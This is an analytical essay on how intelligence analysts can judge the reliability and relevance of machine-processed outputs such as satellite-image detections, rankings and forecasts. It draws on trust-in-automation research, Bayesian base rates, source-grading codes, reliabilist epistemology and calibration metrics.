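# Trust in Machine-Processed Intelligence: Reliability, Relevance and Warning Limits

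## What machine-processed intelligence is and what it means to trust it

Machine-processed intelligence is information for a security decision that software has selected, labelled, scored, summarised or predicted before a person judges it. Examples include a detector's count of aircraft on a runway and an intercepted message that a filter moved to the top of an analyst's queue. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and signals agency GCHQ, uses the narrower term "AI-enriched intelligence" for insights that come wholly or partly from machine learning, including large language models. The wider term also covers the output of older software, such as keyword filters and hand-written scoring rules, because analysts face much the same problem of deciding what to do with a result they did not see the machine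 produce.

Agencies have adopted such software largely because they collect more data than people can look at. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery and maps for the US government, expects incoming data to more than triple in volume by fiscal year 2032. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, Bredenkamp (2026) told a House subcommittee that her analysts use computer vision to detect objects automatically so that they can triage images quickly. The head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, expects AI to make tasks that take days or weeks go "much faster", according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

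Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports a speech by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, who said that AI tools would help draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's standards of analysis and flag trends for analysts to review. He also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first report anywhere with no human involvement, though that depends on what counts as a report. In June 2025, NGA's then director, Frank Whitworth, was already describing products that carry the banner "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that "no human hands" are involved in the template or the dissemination.

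### One image, from collection to decision

Suppose a satellite photographs a military airfield that a government is watching for signs of an attack on a neighbouring country. The airfield is invented, but the steps follow what agencies and a contractor have described publicly.

A collection manager has to choose this airfield over many other places before a satellite photographs it. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a service that will continuously present options to these managers, based on the limits of the satellites, standing needs and current events. The manager still chooses, but from a list made by software. If the airfield is never on that list, it won't be photographed, and no later step can correct the omission.

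The image then passes through a computer vision model. Engineers call running a trained model on new data "inference" and its outputs "detections". A detection is typically a box around part of the image, labelled with a class name and a score. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract under which a satellite company supplies NGA with detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars. The system processes images automatically and delivers detections within hours of collection. At this step, software replaces the analyst's search through the image. Human choices still affect the results indirectly, because annotators labelled the training images and an engineer set the score below which the system discards a box.

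The next step is ranking. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) put the flow at millions of detections a day and said that NGA uses AI to help sift them. For the airfield, a program might compare today's count of aircraft with the usual count and place the site high or low in an analyst's queue. This is arguably the largest transfer of judgement in the chain, because an analyst can overrule a wrong label when she sees it but can't correct a low rank on an image that never reaches her screen.

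A language model might then condense the detections, the site's recent history and some related reporting into a paragraph noting fourteen transport aircraft, compared with the usual five. Here software, rather than a person, chooses what is worth mentioning. If the paragraph leaves out an annual exercise that falls in the same week, it will mislead the reader even if every word in it is true.

The all-source analyst, who combines material from every kind of collection, writes a report only at this point. Machine results can enter during collection, as here, or during the analyst's own stage. In either case, Hughes and colleagues hold the assessment body responsible for putting those results in context and telling decision-makers about their limits. The report goes to a minister who must decide, for example, whether to move forces or send an envoy. The phrase "an unusual build-up of transport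 aircraft" depends on how the software selected where to look, identified the objects, ranked the sites and filtered out material. The minister sees none of this unless the analyst points it out.

### The kinds of output

An output is one result from the machine. The six common kinds of output are different kinds of claim, and a check that settles whether one is true can be useless for another.

| Output | At the airfield | The proposition to check |
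|---|---|---|
| Label | "Transport aircraft", on one box | The object belongs to this class |
| Score | 0.87, beside the label | The evidence favours the label this strongly, on the model's own scale |
| Ranked list | Third of 900 sites | By the list's measure, this site deserves attention before those below it |
| Alert | "Count above normal" | A quantity has crossed a preset line, and someone should look now |
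| Summary | A paragraph on the week's activity | The text matches its sources and omits nothing that would change the reader's view |
| Forecast | "70% chance of mass take-offs within ten days" | The event has this probability of happening by this date |

A second analyst can check the label against the picture in a minute, but has to wait until the ten days are up to check the forecast. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right probability. The ranked list only compares items with each other, so something comes first even on a day when little happens. The score looks like a probability but may not be one.

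Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. Puzzles have definite answers that new information can supply, such as whether there are tanks in a wood. Mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time, depend on human behaviour, and an analyst may know only which signs to look for. Labels mostly concern puzzles, while forecasts often concern mysteries. The British officials whom Hughes and colleagues studied seem to have recognised the difference, since they generally had more confidence in AI for identifying events than for working out causes. However, even a label comes from a probabilistic calculation, and a screen that shows the word without the number hides this.

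### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "we trust the system" can mean that people think well of it, that it works, or that they use it. Automation researchers use a separate term for each meaning. Trust is a person's expectation that an output is right enough to use. Trustworthiness is the machine's actual capability at the task. Reliance is whether the person acts on the output or sets it aside.

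*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review, gives the standard account. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal when that person faces uncertainty and has something to lose. Earlier writers had called trust a belief, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See put these in a sequence in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or doubt. An operator may trust a tool but lack the time to switch it on, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. An analyst may doubt a ranking but work down it anyway because she has 900 sites to review in eight hours.

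Figures on use are therefore weak evidence of trust and no evidence of trustworthiness. Whitworth reported that NGA Maven, the agency's programme for detecting objects in imagery and video, had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March of the year before. He also reported that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80% in a year. The first figure measures reliance and the second measures speed. The agency's accreditation scheme for models, which had approved two by May 2025, is at least intended to assess trustworthiness.

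Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. On a graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust is the diagonal; overtrust lies above the line and distrust below it. They add two conditions because matching on average isn't enough. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability. Someone who feels "fairly confident" in both a superb detector and a mediocre one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An analyst with high specificity might trust a detector for aircraft on bare concrete but doubt it for vehicles under trees, and might trust it less on the morning after snow. Trust that meets all these conditions rises and falls with how often the machine is right in the current conditions.

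Lee and See sort the grounds for such trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). They report that trust resting on a single ground tends to be fragile. For example, an analyst who knows only that a detector did well last year has no basis for judging how it will do when the imagery changes. Also knowing that its designers trained it on desert airfields would give the analyst a reason to be careful with an arctic one.

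Parasuraman and Riley (1997) name two ways of getting reliance wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, in which people depend on automation when they shouldn't, stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Disuse is under-reliance, in which people neglect automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley say that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. They also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effects on the people who must work with it.

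Both failures are described as if a person chooses either to accept the output or to reject it. Lee and See themselves call this on-or-off view of reliance a simplification. It fits triage poorly, because an analyst relies on the ranking for every item she never opens, without doing or deciding anything. If she relies on it too much in this way, she never has an occasion to notice it.

### The basic rates

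To say how trustworthy a detector is, one has to sort a set of cases by whether each contains the thing sought and whether the machine flagged it, then count the cases in each group.

| | Aircraft present | Aircraft absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Hit | False alarm |
| Not flagged | Miss | Correct rejection |

Five quantities come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of cases in which the thing sought is present before the machine reports (the left column as a share of the whole table).
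- The hit rate is the share of real cases that the machine flags (hits as a share of the left column).
- The false alarm rate is the share of empty cases that the machine flags (false alarms as a share of the right column).
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real (hits as a share of the top row).
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an output is if a hypothesis is true than if its rival is true (for a flag, the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate).

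Hit rate and precision have the same numerator, and people often confuse them. A developer can measure the hit rate by testing a detector on images with known contents. An analyst looking at a flag wants the precision, and calculating it from the hit rate by Bayes' rule also requires the base rate and the false alarm rate. NGA lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the aims that Maven has served, but gives none of these four figures alongside that claim.

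The table is less reliable than it looks. In a search over a wide area, someone has to decide what counts as a case. Cutting the same image into smaller tiles creates thousands of new empty cases, which can lower the false alarm rate without reducing the number of false alarms. The bottom row is even less reliable because analysts look at what the machine flagged, so an agency may know its hits and false alarms quite well but have little idea of its misses.

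### Reliability and relevance

Reliability is how dependably an output shows, under stated conditions, what its user takes it to show about the world. Relevance is how much the output, if correct, should change a decision or the judgement behind it. An output can have either one without the other.

Suppose the government watching the airfield has to decide whether to evacuate its embassy next door. The detector correctly reports five transport aircraft, the same number as on nearly every day for two years. Analysts would expect to see those five whether or not an attack was coming, so the output is reliable but has no bearing on the evacuation. Then an alert reports that mobile missile launchers have left their garrison, which, if true, would justify leaving tonight. But this detector confuses launchers with fuel lorries of about the same length, and the lorries drive out every morning, so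 the alert is highly relevant but close to worthless as evidence.

Relevance also depends on who is using the intelligence. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an NGA director separates the agency's warning mission, which looks for departures from a baseline, from its targeting mission, which has to tell combatants from non-combatants. An unusual cluster of vehicles at a crossroads may matter a good deal to a warning analyst before anyone knows whose they are, but a targeting officer can't use it until someone finds out.

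Some failures of reliability look like failures of relevance. Dstl gives the example of analysts who use Twitter data on how people in one county feel about an election to predict the vote in another. The data may be an excellent measure of feeling in the first county, but nobody has shown that it reliably predicts the vote in the second. So the first step in assessing any output is to establish exactly what its user takes it to show, and in what conditions.

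Conditions drift after a system has passed its tests, but its output may look the same. A warning limit is a preset value of a monitored quantity, like the limits marked on an aircraft's engine gauges. When the quantity reaches that value, the user knows that a conclusion needs further checks. For the aircraft detector, the quantity might be the share of recent flags that proved false, or a measure of how much current images differ from those engineers tested it on.

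## Reliability: whether an output indicates what it is taken to indicate

People who call a detector reliable can mean four things. They may mean that it gives the same answer whenever it processes the same image (repeatability), or that it did well on a set of images with known contents (test accuracy). They may also mean that it responds to the thing its users care about rather than to something that often appears with it (validity), or that they can depend on it for the images arriving today (dependability). An analyst needs dependability, but repeatability and test accuracy are much easier for a developer to demonstrate.

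Software is often repeatable without being accurate. An unaltered trained detector will normally give the same image tile the same label every time. If it mistakes a fuel lorry in that tile for a missile launcher, it will repeat the mistake, so a second run adds no evidence. Language models often lack even repeatability, because their usual settings let the wording, and sometimes the content, vary between runs.

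A well-known face classifier was accurate in tests, but its output was not a valid indicator of criminality. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted for crimes or had convictions. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, reports that the network scored 0.954 and takes this to mean that it was right about 95% of the time. The score is actually the chance that the network rates a random photograph from the "criminal" group above a random one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had presumably found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

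Durán objects that this difference doesn't justify calling anyone a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on law and on disputed social and psychological accounts of offending, but the network was given only faces. More testing of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the test labels used the same proxy for criminality as the training data.

Security software is open to the same mistake. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* cites reporting that, in Gaza, regularly changing phone numbers can count, along with other indicators, towards someone being coded as a combatant. Civilians there often change numbers because they have lost their phones or service during the fighting.

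A valid system can still fail in a new place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggests diagnoses and treatments for cancer patients, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Durán describes such systems as only "locally" reliable. The comparison is imperfect, since doctors in two countries can differ without either being wrong, and reports have called many of IBM's claims inflated. Similarly, security software that treats digging beside a road at night as a sign of bomb-laying may work in one country but fail in another where, as Just Security notes, road crews work at night because it is cooler.

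### What one flag is worth

Even a detector that is reliable in all four senses can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a detector of mobile missile launchers has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and these rates hold for today's images. An analyst runs it on 100,000 image tiles, 100 of which contain a launcher. It flags 95 of those 100 tiles and 1% of the 99,900 empty ones, which is 999. Of the 1,094 flags, 95 are correct, so precision is 8.7%.

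Bayes' rule gives the same result from the rates alone:

precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

If one tile in a thousand holds a launcher, the share of the detector's flags that are real is 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.00999), or 8.7%. If one tile in ten holds a launcher, about 91% of the same detector's flags are real.

| | 1 tile in 1,000 holds a launcher | 1 tile in 10 holds a launcher |
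|---|---|---|
| Tiles with a launcher | 100 | 10,000 |
| Real tiles flagged | 95 | 9,500 |
| Empty tiles flagged | 999 | 900 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Launchers among unflagged tiles | 5 in 98,906 | 500 in 89,600 |

The likelihood ratio is 95 in both columns, meaning that a flag is 95 times as probable if a launcher is there as if it isn't. A flag is therefore equally strong evidence in both regions, but the odds of a launcher before any flag are different. A flag raises the odds from 1:999 to 95:999 in the sparse region, and from 1:9 to 95:9 in the dense region. In the sparse region, the probability of a launcher rises about 87-fold but still reaches only about 9%, so a flag there is an excellent reason to look at the tile but a very poor reason to bomb it.

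The analyst often doesn't know the base rate, since armies hide their launchers. If she can say only that it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, the precision is between 9% and 32%. She should report that range instead of the 95% hit rate, which would mislead readers.

To reach 90% precision in the sparse region without losing any hits, engineers would have to lower the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,500. Alternatively, the agency could run a second detector with the same rates over the flagged tiles. If the two detectors' errors were unrelated, both would flag about 90 real tiles and 10 empty ones, raising precision to 90%. But if the same fuel lorries trigger false alarms in both, nearly all the false flags will remain and the second detector will do little to improve precision.

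Unflagged tiles are evidence too. An unflagged tile has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing a launcher in the sparse region and about a 1 in 180 chance in the dense region. If an analyst finds no imagery to support a human source's report, and only a machine has examined most of the imagery, the weight she can give that absence depends on the machine's hit rate for the reported object.

### Choosing a measure of performance

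The launcher detector classifies 99.0% of the tiles in the sparse region correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of them correctly. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is therefore a poor way to judge a detector whenever its target is rare, as it usually is in warning work.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a RAND study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, describes a hypothetical case in which the more accurate of two systems is less useful. An imagery analyst receives 10,000 images a day, of which 10 are useful, and has time to open 100. If she chooses at random, she finds one useful image every ten days on average. The first system is 98% accurate and has a hit rate of 62%. It flags about 206 images a day, roughly 6 of them useful, so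 she finds 3 useful images a day on average. The second is 99% accurate but has a hit rate of 10%. It flags about 101 images a day, and she finds 1 useful image.

Describing a yes-or-no detector takes two numbers, because its performance on real cases is independent of its performance on empty ones. Engineers usually quote recall (the hit rate) with either precision or specificity (one minus the false alarm rate). Any single figure combines the two numbers, so whoever chooses that figure also decides, perhaps without realising it, how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Accuracy treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, which is absurd for a missile warning system. The right weighting is hard to set because, as Ish and colleagues point out, the disruption from a false alarm and the lives lost in a surprise attack aren't in the same units.

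They avoid having to put a value on a miss by fixing the analyst's available time and asking what share of the useful items she will find. False alarms use up some of that time, which an agency can count. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best threshold makes the system flag exactly as many items as she can review. If it flags more, the pool fills up with weaker candidates, and if it flags fewer, she finishes the list and goes back to choosing at random. The best threshold therefore changes with staffing, so an agency that halves its team of reviewers should retune the detector, even though neither the detector nor the enemy has changed.

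This works for systems that direct an analyst's attention, and largely for those that direct sensors. It works less well for software that draws conclusions by itself, because the consequences of a wrong conclusion depend on what a minister does with it. Ish and colleagues suggest holding machine-written reports to the standards that agencies already apply to human analysts.

They are also cautious about the popular standard of "human equivalent" performance. A machine with the same error rates as a person may make different errors. For example, people might struggle with badly lit images and the machine with crowded ones. Replacing people with the machine would then help at dusk but hurt if the adversary parks his launchers among other vehicles. If people used to check a sample and the machine now checks everything, the same false alarm rate also produces many more false alarms.

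Test results are also estimates. In another of the study's examples, a tank detector that gets 72 of 100 test images right might have a true accuracy anywhere from 62.5% to 80%. If a developer reports accuracy separately for ten types of tank, each with a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true figure, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one range does not contain it. More test images do not help if they differ from the images the detector will process in use, which is a sampling problem.

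### Grading a machine as a source

Intelligence services graded reliability long before they had detectors. British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty Code during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it. An officer gives each report a letter that grades the source and a number that grades the information. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe the code as widely used in defence and security since the 1940s.

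*Intelligence source and information reliability*, an online encyclopedia article, reproduces a US Army field manual's wording for rating sources by letter and information by number. An A source leaves no doubt about its authenticity, trustworthiness or competency and has a history of complete reliability. A B source has a history of "mostly valid information", and the ratings continue down to E, a history of invalid information. F means the officer has too little information to judge the source. A 1 means the information is logical, consistent with other relevant information and confirmed by independent sources, while a 2 means it is probably true.

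It makes sense to grade the source and the claim separately, because an honest agent can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. The two grades correspond roughly to two parts of the Bayesian calculation, with the letter describing the source's record and the number describing how probable the claim is once the officer has considered everything else.

Officers are supposed to judge the source and the information independently, but experiments going back to the 1960s have found that the two ratings move together, and that the credibility of the message counts for more than the reliability of the source. Irwin and Mandel argued in 2019 that such rating schemes mask the subjectivity of an assessment when they should guide it. The wording supports their argument, since "mostly valid" could mean 60% or 95%. One officer's B may therefore be another's C, and the letter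 doesn't show the reader how the officer interpreted the scale. An A also combines a judgment of whether a source is who it claims to be with a judgment of whether it knows what it's talking about.

These problems become worse when the source is a machine. Imagine grading the launcher detector on its history of valid information. In the sparse region, more than nine flags in ten have been false, which looks like an E. In the dense region, more than nine in ten have been right, which looks like a B. It is the same detector with the same error rates. The letter has recorded its precision, and precision depends on how many launchers there are. A grade that an analyst could carry from one region to another would have to specify:

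- the hit rate and the false alarm rate, kept apart from any assumption about the base rate
- the exact claim the figures apply to ("launcher of this class, in a tile of this size")
- the version of the software and the score above which it flags
- the sensors, seasons and terrain in the tests, with the number of cases and the date
- who established the true contents of the test images, and how.

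A detector used outside the conditions it was tested in should be rated F, however well it did in the tests. Two detectors trained on the same photographs aren't independent sources, so a claim shouldn't be rated 1 just because they agree on it.

### Believing a process that nobody can follow

An officer grading a human agent can ask how the agent came to know something. An analyst can't get a comparable answer from a neural network, because its label results from millions of arithmetical steps that mean nothing to her individually. Philosophers of science faced this difficulty earlier with computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, called their answer "computational reliabilism". It can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

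1. Nobody can inspect and check every step by which a complex computation reaches its result. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process "essentially epistemically opaque".
2. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing the result.
3. Justification doesn't require this. A person is justified in believing something if the belief comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
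4. People can show from outside that a computation is reliable, without following its steps.
5. Anyone who offers such outside evidence must be ready to defend the method that produced it.

So an opaque process can justify belief, provided that people have shown it to be reliable.

The third premise comes from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, who illustrates it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but an equally good cup that an unreliable machine made by luck is no evidence about tomorrow's. An analyst who acted on a correct flag last week is in much the same position, because she can't tell from one success whether the machine that produced it is reliable.

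Goldman's original theory doesn't require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that requirement in the fifth premise. It suits intelligence work, where someone has to defend a judgement to a sceptical reader. It also creates a chain, since the method used to check the detector needs checking too. Durán and Formanek say they can't tell where the chain ends.

Most of the practical difficulty lies in the fourth premise. Durán and Formanek name four sources of outside evidence. The strongest is verification and validation: checking that the program correctly implements its model, then comparing its results with the world. Next is robustness analysis, which looks for results that hold across differently built models. Their example is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individuals and the other movements between populations. The simulations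 gave very similar timings for the epidemic's peak, though the share of people affected was 5 to 10% higher in one. The remaining sources are a history of successes and failures with similar techniques, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

That order is hard to apply to hidden military targets. Validation requires known answers, which an adversary works hard to conceal. Testing robustness requires models with different weaknesses, but detectors trained on the same few photographs of a launcher will have the same ones. Durán and Formanek note that climate science has to rely more on expert knowledge because data for validation are scarce. Much of intelligence is in the same position, so it often has to rely most on expert knowledge, the weakest kind of evidence.

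Durán has since extended the account to machine learning. Besides technical performance, he considers whether a system draws on established knowledge of its subject and whether it has withstood scrutiny by other researchers. The face classifier does well on technical performance but fails on established knowledge. The extended account covers validity as well as accuracy, but it makes reliability much harder to measure, since nobody knows how to weigh a good test score against a doubtful concept.

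Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, asks how a procedure's merits transfer to its results, and whether anyone can call a device reliable while ignoring its internal features. The objection has some force. An engineer who learned that a launcher detector was responding to camouflage nets would have good reason to distrust it, even though the flaw might not affect its record until the enemy stopped using nets. Humphreys raises a separate worry about rare but grave errors. If a system with an excellent record picks out an innocent person as a suspect, that one mistake may be reason enough to stop calling it reliable, even though it barely changes the system's average accuracy.

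### Which past cases count

Calling a process reliable assumes that we know which process we mean. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that any full version of reliabilism has to identify the processes it relies on, and that this is hard to do. Every run of a detector belongs to many types of process at once. For example, one run might count as running the software, running it on winter imagery, and running it on snow under a low sun.

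The choice can change the answer completely. Say that the detector has just processed a tile showing the snowy edge of a forest at dusk, and that its record on tiles known to contain launchers looks like this (the figures are invented):

| Class of past cases | Launchers found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tiles | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |
| Winter tiles | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Snow with a low sun | 5 of 10 | 50% |
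| This valley | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All four rates are correct, and the new tile belongs to all four classes. The widest class has plenty of cases, but most were photographed in conditions unlike the new tile's. The narrower classes contain cases more like the new tile, but too few to give a rate we can trust. Narrowing the class further doesn't help, because it ends with a class containing only this tile, and then "the process is reliable" means only "the output is right".

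Some philosophers have hoped that statistics could pick the reference class. Dutant and Olsson, in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, examine one such proposal, by James Beebe, which Goldman considered an interesting candidate. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, distinguish two versions of the difficulty. They hold that purely statistical tools can't solve the problem of finding the right probability for a single individual. But they argue that when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, statistical tools can keep the problem small.

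An agency that processes millions of tiles can compare the detector's results with the truth in many overlapping groups (by season, terrain, sensor and time of day) and correct the figures wherever they are off. This is less help to an analyst with one snowy tile. She can use the narrowest class that has enough cases for a stable rate and is defined by features that plausibly affect the errors. Snow qualifies because it hides tracks and changes outlines, while the day of the week does not. But deciding which features qualify takes expertise, so a reliability figure that looks purely statistical still depends on someone's judgement that the new case is like the old ones.

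None of this refutes computational reliabilism, in my judgement-free reading of its terms: it restricts what anyone can claim with it.

An analyst can call the detector reliable only for a named class of cases, such as launchers on bare ground in summer, and she must give her reader a reason to think that today's tile belongs to that class.

### Plans, forecasts and enemy intent

Someone could in principle check the outputs discussed so far by looking. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is the wrong standard for much of what commanders now want from AI. He accepts it for classifiers, since an operator can check whether a vehicle is a tank and engineers can retrain the model if it isn't. He thinks reliability helps least with plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent. Nobody can know in advance whether these are right,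 and people may still disagree afterwards, because the best available plan can fail and one based on a spurious correlation can work.

Pfaff counts these problems as mysteries rather than puzzles, with no objectively correct solution that more data could bring closer. He also objects that reliability is a property of the model alone, whereas understanding in a headquarters comes from people, software and procedures working together. (A further objection, that reliable machines make their users inattentive, concerns human behaviour more than evidence.)

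His alternative is "fit", or how well the whole arrangement of people and machines suits its environment. His longer study, Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, opens with an example. A model flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley as unusual, because they are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers guess that the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They direct the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea, and the assessment changes as evidence comes in.

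Pfaff would judge this system by three kinds of fit. Representational fit is whether the system detected the odd spacing and presented it clearly without overloading the staff. Inferential fit is whether the explanations are plausible, coherent and suited to the context. Adaptive fit is whether the explanations lead to timely decisions and whether feedback improves the next round. The reasoning involved is abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for the evidence.

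This describes good staff work well, and it draws attention to a failure that error rates miss, in which every vehicle is labelled correctly but the staff misunderstands what the vehicles are for. But a competent deception is also plausible and coherent. A feint works because the false explanation fits the evidence. A headquarters could have clear displays, sensible hypotheses and quick revisions, and still be wrong about the enemy for months. The only way to find out is to compare its assessments with what happened, so its track record is still needed. Pfaff seems to allow for this, since he wants staffs to assess fit over repeated cycles and says in the longer study that his framework complements reliabilist approaches.

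Another reply to his objection is that an answer unknown in advance can still become known later. A forecast of mass take-offs within ten days has a definite result on the eleventh day. One result proves little, but an agency can collect several hundred forecasts that each gave a 70% probability and check whether about 70% of the events happened. Forecasting then has a measurable record, so computational reliabilism applies to it as it does to a detector.

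The reply works for frequent events with clear outcomes, such as missile tests, border closures or ship departures. It weakens as events become rarer. Twenty forecasts at 70% should produce fourteen events on average, but anything from ten to eighteen would be unsurprising, so a record of that size is too small to distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one. Few governments face twenty possible invasions in a decade. Pooling invasions with border closures gives a larger sample but brings back the problem of choosing a class, because skill at forecasting one may not carry over to the other.

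Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a warning of attack leads a government to move troops to the border and the enemy then does not attack, the warning is recorded as a false alarm, though it may have been correct when it was made. An adversary who learns what the software looks for can also change his habits, and the old records then no longer describe how he behaves.

There may be no known answer against which to score an output about intent or plans. A leader may not have decided whether to attack, or may change his mind, and historians can argue about his intent for decades. A commander carries out one plan and never sees how the others would have gone. Human analysis has the same difficulty. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, finds none of the three tests that intelligence communities have used perfect: whether the analysis met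 standards of tradecraft, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker.

An analyst can break such an output into the claims it depends on. A machine-written plan to block a road depends on claims about how much weight a bridge can bear, how much fuel is available and where an enemy brigade is, and each of these belongs to a class of claims with a track record. An assessment that the enemy intends to attack depends on vehicle counts and observed movements, which people can check, but the inference from those movements to an intention has no comparable track record. The analyst should mark that inference as a judgement when she passes the assessment on, so that a minister doesn't assume it is as reliable as the vehicle counts.

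## Stated confidence: when a machine's certainty can be used

An analyst with no usable track record for a snowy tile at dusk still has the confidence score beside the label, which measures how strongly the machine's calculation favours that output. Dependable scores would make it easier to choose a class of past cases, because each case would come with its own estimate. But checking whether scores are dependable requires comparing many of them with the truth in similar conditions.

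An image classifier computes a raw total for each class its designers listed. A step called softmax then raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of the results. Totals of 4.2 for "launcher" and 2.0 for "fuel lorry" become scores of 0.90 and 0.10. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the arithmetic doesn't tie them to how often the label is right. They also cover only the listed classes, so a classifier with no class for inflatable decoys can label one a launcher with a score of 0.95.

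### Measuring calibration

Score calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of outputs at that confidence that prove right. (Calibrated trust, by contrast, is a property of a person.) Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition, in which a system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1:

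probability that the label is right, given a stated confidence of p = p

So out of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. Nobody can check this for every possible value of p, so engineers sort outputs into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each group:

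ECE = sum over groups of (share of all outputs in the group × |share right − average stated confidence|)

Suppose a detector produces 2,000 outputs, half at 0.9 and half at 0.6, and analysts later establish the truth for all of them.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Gap | Share of outputs | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 550 (55%) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
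| All | 2,000 | 1,150 (57.5%) | | | **0.175** |

On average, the detector overstated its chance of being right by 17.5 percentage points. This average understates the error in the outputs that matter most, since people tend to act on high scores and the gap at 0.9 is 30 points. If only 100 of the 2,000 outputs had scored 0.9, with the same 60% right, the ECE would have been about 0.06, but a score of 0.9 would have been no more reliable. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which is 0.30 here.

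The ECE also depends on how the outputs are grouped. If 75% of the outputs had been right at both 0.9 and 0.6 confidence, an engineer who put them all into one group would find an average confidence of 0.75, an accuracy of 75% and no error. With a separate group for each confidence level, the error would be 0.15. An agency that receives an ECE from a supplier should therefore ask for the table used to calculate it.

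### Calibrated and useless

A system can have no calibration error and still not help an analyst decide where to look. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites hold a launcher. A program that gives every site a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish one site from another. A second program gives 100 sites a probability of 80%, and 80 of them hold launchers. It gives the other 900 a probability of about 2.2%, and 20 of those hold launchers. This program also has no calibration error, and an analyst who checked only its top 100 sites would find 80 launchers, compared with about ten in 100 sites chosen at random.

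The missing quality is discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to real cases than to empty ones. The Brier score is one measure that reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a real case counts as 1 and an empty one as 0. Lower scores are better. The first program scores 0.090 and the second 0.036. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026), a study of satellite-image models, uses the Brier score alongside ECE because it reflects both qualities.

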